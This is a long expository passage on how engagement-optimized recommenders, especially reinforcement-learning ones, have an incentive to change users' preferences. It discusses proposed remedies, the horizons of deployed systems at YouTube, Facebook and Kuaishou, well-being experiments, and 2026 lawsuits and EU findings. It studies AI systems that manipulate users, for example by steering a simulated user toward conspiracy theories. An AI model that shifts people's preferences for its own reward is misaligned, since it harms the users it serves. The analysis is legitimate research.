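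Σ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳⁿᵈ]

where uₜʳⁿᵈ is what the preferences would have been under the random recommender, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The policy therefore does best when its choices suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with a random feed.

In the earlier example, the penalized policy's choice depends on the weights. Suppose A and B are two of 100 items. Over 100 showings, B scores 55.8 for current preferences, 20 for initial ones, and about 21 for natural ones, which stay close to the initial ones because a random feed would rarely show B. With equal weights, B totals about 96.8 and A totals 90, so the policy still picks B. Doubling the two added weights gives B about 138 and A 150, and the policy switches to A. If A and B were the only two items, the random feed would create most of the taste for B, and the natural-shift term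 would barely penalize showing it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80. Reinforcement learning drove them strongly to 270, and a myopic policy did so less strongly. The table gives the published scores.

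| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the unpenalized reinforcement-learning policy did 35% worse than the unpenalized myopic policy, which did 40% worse than the penalized reinforcement-learning policy. The penalized policies were trained on this sum, so their good results aren't surprising. The comparison between the two unpenalized policies is more informative because neither was trained on it. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% but made the recommendations worse than useless by the users' original preferences.

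The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a loss, since they run large experiments to gain a fraction of a percent.

Those results used the users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained policies on users simulated by the learned model, the penalized policy still scored far higher than the unpenalized, manipulative one, at 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the manipulative policy's score at 7.17, about twice the actual figure. A company could use such a model to choose between policies, but not to reliably estimate how much harm one would do.

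The rules for how users changed came from an economic theory, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. The experiment therefore tests the remedy but provides very little evidence about how often real recommenders need one.

### Removing the incentive

Another approach lets preferences change but doesn't reward the recommender for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example. They train the system to count only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. It scores each action by the reward that would follow if the delicate part developed as it would have under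 some default action.

In the paper's simplest illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short way. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person without giving it an incentive to keep them out of the river.

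In the choice between A and B, such an objective values each showing of B at 0.20, no matter how many came before, so the recommender picks A. If the user develops a taste for B elsewhere, the recommender detects this and starts showing B. An advantage over making the whole system myopic is that the recommender can still plan ahead for other things, such as earning loyalty through good service. But after six accidental showings of B, it would switch to B for the same reason the greedy policy does.

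Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommender could try to change. Interests drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the site's rules make users more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

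The method thus makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to being pulled in many directions. But they also note that the content someone finds most interesting, given what they already believe, might radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize people by giving them what they like, even if it was not optimized to change their beliefs.

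Measurement is also a problem, because over more than one step no experiment, not even a perfect A/B test, can identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. The company would need a simulation of its users that it trusted, as it would for the penalty. Someone also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is an ethical question.

### Changes that users would welcome

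Both remedies treat preference change as suspect whether or not the user welcomes it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that for this reason neither can work. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film and wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. He would be better off with a recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms than with one that left his tastes unchanged.

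People also care how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these concerns preference-change preferences. A person might be glad to become interested in politics by reading and arguing, but object to acquiring the same interest because a feed had influenced them without their knowledge. The paper separates preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Neither the penalty nor the path-specific objective can distinguish permissible change from manipulation.

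Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them say whether they want it to continue. They acknowledge the danger that a system could first influence users' meta-preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) and then obtain their sincere consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to change.

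They are right that causal analysis can't show which changes are welcome, but the remedies may still be useful without that knowledge. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes, and a company might reasonably prefer that to ignoring preference change. The two ideas can also be combined. If a user says they would like to read more long articles, the company could add the preferences they describe to the penalty formula as another safe shift. The formula would then reward the recommender for helping them change in that direction.

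### When the user's own judgement changes

Asking users what they want raises a further difficulty, because their answer can depend on when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now would want never to see them, even if he came to believe them, but if he became a believer, he would want always to see them, even if he later stopped believing.

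In the mathematical version, the system chooses at each step whether to influence Bob. Bob currently rates being influenced at −100, but once he is a believer he rates it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it always influences him when more than two steps remain. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when clicking. Here Russell's argument doesn't rely on a gap between clicks and value, because the system would score higher by changing Bob even if he rated every step honestly.

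Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him in this case. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when he joined the platform, the same rule would make the system show them to him forever, even after he might otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in, and it affects any remedy that always judges by initial preferences, including the first of the two safe shifts in the 2022 penalty.

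They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, and conclude that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so restrictive that the system would often do nothing. Shortening the planning horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence but can create incentives for others. They suspect that no objective is correct, because the same numbers can fit a good influence or a bad one, depending on the situation. For example, if the system were introducing Bob to something he would later be glad to know about, most people would want it to go ahead. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

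One response is to limit influence without deciding which preferences are right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in one step and a budget for the total shift over a period, both measured against what would have happened under a baseline policy. If the baseline in the earlier example is to keep showing A, any per-step cap below 0.02 would rule out B. A looser cap with a small total budget would allow a few showings, enough for the user to find out what B is like. A regulator would have a definite limit to check, but the company would still have to estimate what its users would have wanted under a policy they never experienced.

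## How far ahead deployed recommenders optimize

The argument that a recommender gains by changing its users assumes that its objective counts what users do later. Some companies have deployed such objectives, with horizons that seem to range from a few hours to perhaps a few weeks. Their tests suggest that looking ahead can raise engagement, but none measured whether users' preferences changed. A company can also select for long-term results without a model that plans ahead, by keeping whichever version of its product brings more people back.

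### The discount factor

In the long-horizon sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, a response t steps from now has weight γᵗ. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps count.

| γ | Weight 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | Sum of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |

How far ahead a system looks depends on both the discount factor γ and the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a system that takes one step per 30-second video looks about 50 minutes ahead, while one that takes one step per day looks more than three months ahead.

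The manipulation argument requires a longer planning horizon when people change more slowly. In the earlier example, each showing of item B raised its click probability by 0.02, and a planner chose B once γ was above about 0.84. If each showing added 0.002, γ would have to be above about 0.98. A change in someone's politics that takes months would require an even longer horizon.

### Two systems at YouTube

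YouTube has tested at least two recommenders that learn from delayed rewards. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that proposes videos for the home page and the panel beside the current video. It uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. A video the user doesn't click earns no immediate reward. For a clicked video, the system adds up rewards for the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so what the user watches a week later doesn't count toward that video's reward.

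The algorithm learns from logs that older recommenders produced, so it needs a correction. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the worst items appear most often in the logs. Without the correction, REINFORCE learns to favour middling items and averages 5.5 points, because the best items are rare in the logs. The correction weights each example by the new policy's probability of choosing the item, divided by the old policy's. With it, REINFORCE settles on the item worth 10.

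On YouTube itself, the correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos. It didn't significantly change viewing time, though users watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, to account for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. These gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, because each winning version became the control for the next test.

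Neither figure measures the benefit of a longer horizon, because both arms of each test used the same reward. Chen and colleagues don't publish the discount factor or the full reward formula. Their model is only one of many that generate candidate videos, and a separate ranker selects which candidates users see.

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the horizon. YouTube's home-page ranker scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of cumulative engagement over a period of days, but kept the same network structure, inputs and other predictions in the score. In a three-week test on a small fraction of users, the new version produced sessions with more engagement time. The increase was consistent and statistically significant.

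Their method, SlateQ, deals with the number of possible pages. Even three videos from a list of 20 can make 1,140 different sets, far too many to learn about one by one. SlateQ instead estimates the value of each video and combines the estimates:

value of a page = Σ P(user picks i) × Q(i)

Here Q(i) is the engagement expected from now on if the user picks video i. People visit at irregular intervals, so Ie and colleagues discount by elapsed time. If two visits occur at times t₁ and t₂, engagement at the later one has a relative weight of

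γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c one day, engagement a week later would count 48% as much as engagement now. Ie and colleagues don't disclose either value, or after how many days they stop counting, and they show the size of the gain only in a graph. They also can't say how the system got the extra time. It may have introduced people to channels they were glad to find, or strengthened habits that they would rather not have.

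Both YouTube systems are less able to find long-term strategies than their horizons suggest, because they value a recommendation by what followed it under the existing recommender. In the example with items A and B, if the old policy nearly always showed A, showing B once loses 0.10 clicks and gains almost nothing later, since the old policy goes back to A. Such a learner would keep showing A even at γ = 0.99. If the old policy had shown B half the time, showing B once more would add about 0.3 clicks later, and the learner would start to shift toward B. Repeated retraining can gradually build up a long strategy, but it has to start from choices that earlier versions made fairly often.

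### Notifications at Facebook

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send someone a push notification. The previous system filtered notifications by a weighted sum of predicted responses, much as a feed does. The new one uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward from each available action. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification.

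The system sends a notification only if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. This lets it skip notifications when someone would probably have opened the app anyway, which a model of click probability can't do. A controller adjusts the threshold to keep the mix of sending and dropping close to the old system's.

Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions", but they give no figures and don't state the discount factor. They also used several weeks of data to train a similar model for people who manage Facebook pages. Older models had raised these managers' activity but sent them notifications that they clicked on less often. The new model improved daily, weekly and monthly metrics without lowering the click rate.

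Using a Q-network doesn't prove that planning ahead mattered. If sending a notification changes nothing that affects later rewards, choosing the best immediate action works just as well. Facebook built a tool to check for this before training, but Gauci and colleagues don't report its results for notifications. They report that the new system initially matched the old one in a live test, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on data from its own decisions. They attribute this to more reliable estimates for the actions that the new policy takes. The users' habits may also have changed during the test, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of better estimates.

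### Return visits at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has optimized return visits directly. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a system to minimize the time between visits. Each time the app requests six videos, the system sets the ranking formula's weights for eight predicted reactions, including watch time, likes and comments. The weights can differ for every user and every request.

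Cai and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 within a visit and 0.95 from one visit to the next, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 20 visits, or about five days for someone who opens the app four times a day. They also reward the system for watch time and interactions, because return times are noisy and arrive hours late.

They compared horizons only in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. When a simplified version of the system counted only the next return, simulated users averaged 2.001 days between visits. When it also counted later returns, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the average was 1.961 days, about 2% shorter.

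In the live test, the control group's weights came from the cross-entropy method, an automated search that repeatedly samples sets of weights and moves towards those that score best. After 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than the control group. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. These differences are small, but Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.01% in retention statistically significant on such a platform.

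They treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction and don't report asking users whether they were satisfied. The difference in how often people opened the app kept growing for about 100 days, which could mean the policy was improving, users were becoming more attached to the app, or both.

### What companies have published since 2025

Recent papers contain little evidence that such horizons have become standard for feeds. In July 2026, researchers at the Russian company VK and HSE University wrote in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that developers still typically train retrieval models on myopic objectives. They also argue that the reinforcement learning in OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, aligns its output with a ranker's scores rather than optimizing long-term reward. X's published formula and the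 ranking systems described in recent papers from Kuaishou and ByteDance also rely on predicted reactions to individual items.

The VK team's own model recommends music. Its reward is 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the user hears. Future rewards are discounted by γ = 0.9 per track, which gives a horizon of about ten tracks, or half an hour if tracks last three minutes. Unlike YouTube's correction, the training method accounts for several of the new policy's later choices as well as the current one, which raised the estimated reward. The team tested the model only offline, on a public dataset.

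Companies don't have to publish what they deploy, so objectives like Kuaishou's may be more common in practice than in published papers. The published evidence indicates that some live systems have an incentive to influence what users do over the next hours or days. Much less is known about incentives over months.

### A/B tests as an outer selection loop

A company can favour long-term effects even if every model it trains is myopic. Suppose engineers test two sets of ranking weights for two months, with a million users in each group. At the end, 60.0% of users are still active with the old weights and 60.2% with the new ones. The difference is about three standard errors, so the engineers keep the new weights. No model predicted effects two months ahead, but the company has selected the weights for their effects over that period. The test doesn't distinguish between users who stayed because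 the new weights changed their habits and users who stayed because the service was better.

Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day. They also keep a holdout group of users who get none of the changes, to measure the cumulative effect of many changes over a longer period.

This process resembles the population-based training that led simulated learners to exploit their influence. An outer loop compares whole policies after users have had time to respond, keeps the winners and starts the next round from them. Companies have automated parts of this loop. The control group in Kuaishou's experiment already used weights found by an automated search. Facebook's Horizon platform estimates from logs how an untested policy would perform, so a program can search many policies without testing each one live.

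In other ways, the resemblance is weak. Engineers usually choose changes for a reason rather than at random. They look at several metrics and can reject a winning version they distrust. An A/B test also gives only a few noisy averages for a whole version, so it can't identify which posts changed which users. A learner that assigns credit to individual recommendations can at least try to.

The versions in a test usually share training data too. Chen and colleagues tested on so few YouTube users that nearly all the feedback in the logs came from the control model. Recommenders in the simulated news site learned from the audiences they had changed, so the change could help them make better predictions. A version in a small live test has little chance to benefit this way before launch, though it still scores higher if its users return more often.

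The length of the tests matters most. Chen and colleagues ran theirs for several days, and Ie and colleagues for three weeks. If a company judges thousands of short tests on watch time, its outer loop is fast but optimizes only for the short term, so the company will keep a change that raises watch time in the first week even if users start leaving in the third month. Only a long test, a holdout group or a good prediction of later behaviour can prevent that.

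### How Google users learned to ignore ads

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied this problem for search advertising in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). They examined whether the ads people had seen changed how likely they were to click on later ones. They call a decline ads blindness and an increase ads sightedness.

An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects. Users who see more ads will click differently because the page is different and because they have learned something about the ads. The team's accompanying blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), explains how to separate these effects. The team exposed one group to a change, usually for about three months, and then showed that group and the control group the same ads. Any remaining difference must have come from what people had seen before.

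This method produces no result until the treatment ends, so the team added another group, which saw the changed ads for only one day. Each day, they picked new members for it from people who otherwise saw the normal ads. On any day, the one-day group and the long-term group saw the same version and differed only in their history, so the team could track the learning during the treatment.

They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Relevant ads that led to good pages made users more likely to click in future, and poor ads made them less likely. The number of ads matters partly because showing more means using worse ones, as the blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains.

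Google assigned people to the groups at random, so the results are direct evidence that a deployed system changes its users' later behaviour. They also show that optimizing over a long horizon can favour showing fewer ads. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. Later it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though their post gives no revenue figures.

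An invented example shows how far ahead a company might have to look. Suppose 100 searches produce 10 ad clicks, and adding another ad to the page immediately raises this to 12. Users then gradually lose interest, so that after t days the number of clicks is

9 + 3e^(−t/60)

After two weeks the fuller page still gets 11.4 clicks, and an ordinary A/B test would favour it. It falls behind the original page only after 66 days. A planner that discounted clicks by a daily factor of γ = 0.99 would also choose the extra ad, because the later losses outweigh the early gains only when γ exceeds about 0.992.

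Three-month studies are too slow for everyday decisions, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts how people's clicking will change from short-term measures of ad quality, and used it to evaluate new experiments. This extends the outer loop's horizon to months without making every test last that long. But each training example was an entire long-term study, so they had very few, and they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. LinkedIn has also studied how members' behaviour changes over time in response to ads in its feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports that revenue and engagement often conflict there.

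The Google result is weaker evidence about preferences, because people may just have learned how useful the ads were and adjusted how often they looked at them. The long horizon favoured restraint because users who had seen bad ads clicked less, which cost Google money. A company whose feed keeps people coming back through a habit they regret doesn't lose money this way, and a longer horizon may favour making the habit stronger.

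## What experiments find about time use and well-being

An A/B test that only counts visits can't show whether people are enjoying an app more or have picked up a habit they regret. Economists have tried to separate the two by paying people to leave Facebook for a month and by letting people limit their own screen time. Neither experiment changed a ranking algorithm, so the results apply to whole apps and don't isolate the recommender's effect.

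### What each kind of experiment changes

Someone who deactivates a Facebook account loses the ranked feed, but also group chats, event invitations, ads and relatives' photos. Any change in their mood is the combined effect of losing all of these and doing something else with the time.

A deactivation experiment can give the same result for two users whom a platform harms in different ways. Suppose, using invented numbers on a 100-point scale, that contact with friends on the platform raises one user's mood by 3 points and the ranking lowers it by 4. Leaving would raise this user's mood by 1 point, while switching to a harmless ranking would raise it by 4. The second user's ranking is already harmless, but comparing themselves with old classmates lowers their mood by 1 point. Leaving would also raise this user's mood by 1 point, but changing the ranking would have no effect.

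| What researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Access to the platform | The whole platform, compared with whatever people do instead |
| A payment or limit on use | Habit and self-control, with the app unchanged |
| Autoplay or endless scroll | That feature, under the current ranking |
| The ranking | The ranking, given the posts that people already write |

Expectations are also a bigger problem in experiments where people leave a platform than in experiments that change its ranking. Participants know they have left, and someone who expects to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better. Researchers can change a ranking without telling participants which version they have.

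### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked more than 2,700 US Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 midterm election. The researchers then randomly chose some of the users to deactivate and verified that they did.

People who left Facebook spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their subjective well-being (how happy and satisfied they said they were) improved, and their political views became less polarized. One drawback was that they knew less about the news.

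After the experiment, people who had left used Facebook much less than the control group did, and the difference persisted. They also asked for less money to give it up again. Economists often estimate the benefit of a free service from the payment people would demand to go without it, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that such estimates may be too high. If a hypothetical user asks for $100 before a month away and $80 after it, the drop could mean that they learned they need Facebook less than they thought, or that the month away weakened a habit and they now want Facebook less, which would be a preference shift.

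The experiment provides little evidence about ranking. Everyone in the study had been using the version of the feed that Facebook introduced in January 2018. No group kept the old one, so the researchers couldn't say whether people would have gained less from leaving Facebook before the change.

### Separating habit from self-control

Habit and poor self-control are easy to confuse. Someone who runs every morning has a habit but may not want to run less, while someone who stays up until 3 a.m. watching videos once a year has lapsed in self-control without having a habit. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song built an economic model that includes both and estimated it using a randomized experiment. The 2020 experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to their later policy brief of the same name.

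The experiment had two interventions: a temporary payment for using social media less, and an option for people to limit their own future screen time.

Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less and found that their use stayed lower after the payments ended. This suggests that social media is habit-forming. If using an app today didn't make people want it more tomorrow, use should have returned to its old level immediately. The drop in use during the payment is little evidence of habit, because almost anyone will cut down if the payment is large enough.

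The limits test self-control because they offer no reward, so a person who always stops when they mean to would gain nothing by setting one. But when people could set limits, their use fell substantially. This suggests that they had been using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Some participants may have set limits out of curiosity or to please the researchers, but that wouldn't explain a large reduction very well if it lasted.

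A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects combine. Let a person's daily use in each three-week period be

minutes = 50 + 25 + 0.5 × (minutes in the previous period)

Here 50 is the use they would plan without any habit, 25 is the extra use due to temptation, and the last term is habit. Use settles at 150 minutes a day. The table compares a payment that cuts use by 60 minutes, but only in the first period, with a perfect limit that permanently removes temptation.

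| Period | With the temporary payment | With the permanent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 90 | 125 |
| 2 | 120 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 135 | 106.25 |
| Long run | 150 | 100 |

After the payment ends, half of the reduction carries over from each period to the next, which shows how strong the habit is. The limit reduces use by only 25 minutes at first, but the reduction grows to 50 minutes because lower use weakens the habit. Self-control problems therefore cause a third of this person's use, although temptation directly adds only a sixth.

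Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the experimental data and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends partly on the model, because people could set loose limits or none at all, and the researchers had to infer how much they would use social media without self-control problems. On this estimate, more than two-thirds of use has other causes, so "addiction" may be a misleading word for how a typical person uses these apps, even if it describes some people well. The experiment also took place in the first year of the pandemic, when many people had unusually few other things to do.

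Further evidence suggested that people paid little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. For example, suppose an extra hour a day in one period adds 30 minutes a day in the next, then 15, and so on, for a total of another hour. Someone who ignores habit formation counts only the first hour. This may weaken the argument that unhappy users will leave, because people who underestimate their future use, unlike the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, may keep visiting a feed that makes them worse off.

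The experiment didn't vary what the apps recommended, so the 31% doesn't measure how much use the ranking algorithm causes. People can also spend longer than they meant to in a group chat or on a chronological feed.

### Changing the feed and its features

Experiments that change a platform's ranking are better evidence about recommenders than experiments that take people off the platform. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, people spent less time on the platforms when their feeds were chronological. Twitter's own tests had found the same effect. But a duller feed would also reduce the time people spend, so these results don't show that users were better off.

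The results for mood are mixed. In the study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranked tweets made participants both happier and more upset. The Northwestern team found no loss of enjoyment from a less toxic feed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that people enjoyed that feed more.

The more participants an experiment has, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. With two equal groups and the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, an experiment needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on well-being. For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, it needs about 310,000. Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking people about their well-being beforehand and adjusting for the answers. Platforms have that many users, but surveying them about how they feel is much harder than logging how long they stay.

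A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. If a feed lowered well-being by a full standard deviation for 1% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment with a few thousand people would probably not detect this. Researchers could correctly conclude from it that the feed doesn't make the typical user much unhappier, but not that the feed is safe for everyone.

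Features such as autoplay and endless scroll add another difficulty because their effects may depend on the ranking. The figures below are invented and show daily use in minutes.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 30 | 35 |
| Ranked feed | 40 | 60 |

Autoplay adds 5 minutes to a chronological feed and 20 to a ranked one, because people are more likely to keep watching when the next video suits them. Ranking adds 10 minutes without autoplay and 25 with it. Together they add 30 minutes, and there is no one correct way to divide that total between them. To discover this, researchers need four groups, with neither feature, autoplay only, ranking only, and both. They also need to ask people whether they regret the extra minutes.

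### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have had to assess such combinations without experiments that separate their parts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately about the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had led to addiction and contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors, who were not unanimous, awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

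Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the judge had told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields companies from liability for what their users post. Under that instruction, a jury can decide whether a feed ought to have an end, but it can hardly decide whether a recommender chose harmful videos. The reported findings concern the design as a whole and don't single out the ranking algorithm.

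Kaley's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that it was the only or main cause. Meta argued that she had a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of one minute a day. If that figure is right, endless scroll on YouTube is unlikely to have done her much harm, though autoplay on longer videos could still have had an effect.

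The verdict concerns one person, so it can be right even if the average effect of these platforms is close to zero, and it provides little evidence about the average user. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July (AP, 2026). YouTube had argued throughout the trial that it isn't a social media platform, and both companies had raised Section 230.

The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but several of the test cases that followed have ended without a finding. A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before the trial without payment, according to Duffy's *Florida teen drops addiction case against Meta ahead of second ‘bellwether’ trial* (2026). The four companies also agreed to pay a combined $27 million to settle with a Kentucky school district, according to The Straits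 Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial began in October with two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, and at the end of the month the case was expected to continue against Snap alone, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

New Mexico's court victories over Meta rest on different grounds. A jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation, and a judge later ordered it to pay another $567 million to repair the harm. Meta is challenging both decisions.

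### Settlements that change teenagers' feeds

The largest US case ended in August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, California. The states had alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children and misled the public about the harm. Meta agreed to pay 52 state and territorial attorneys general up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. The National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* reports that the judge approved the deal.

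Under Meta's settlement, teenagers will get a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. They will also be able to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalized, but the ranked feed remains the default. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) says Meta doesn't have to change autoplay or endless scroll. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, a law scholar's commentary, describes curbs on both features as the core of the agreement. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the commentary's examples are the scrolling prompts and an option to turn autoplay off, and both features stay in place for anyone who ignores the prompts and the option.

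Perhaps few teenagers would use such options. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted certain safety tools, and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young US users' accounts through Meta's tools. If 2% of teenagers switched to the chronological feed, and switching raised their well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, the average gain across all teenagers would be 0.002 standard deviations.

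TikTok went further on this point in a later settlement with Alabama, worth at least $100 million. The terms include a non-personalized default feed for teenagers, daily limits and pauses, according to Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026). The new feed could reveal a lot about what personalization does to teenagers. But if TikTok introduces it at the same time as the daily limit and the night-time block, nobody will be able to tell which measure caused any change in sleep or mood. Giving randomly chosen accounts the new feed a few months before the other measures would make it possible to measure the feed's effect separately.

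Neither settlement is a court finding about what a ranking algorithm does. Companies settle for many reasons, and Meta faced up to $1.4 trillion in potential penalties in Oakland.

### The European Commission's cases

The European Commission has addressed recommenders more directly, though so far only in preliminary findings. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. In a preliminary finding, the Commission sets out its case, and the company can then examine the evidence and reply. If the final decision goes against the company, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

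In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to features such as endless scroll and autoplay, which it said can put users into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted changes such as effective breaks, a gradual end to endless scroll and an adapted recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

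In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. It suggested turning off autoplay and endless scroll by default and making recommendations less focused on engagement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. Changing the recommendations this way would change the objective itself, which neither US settlement requires for adults.

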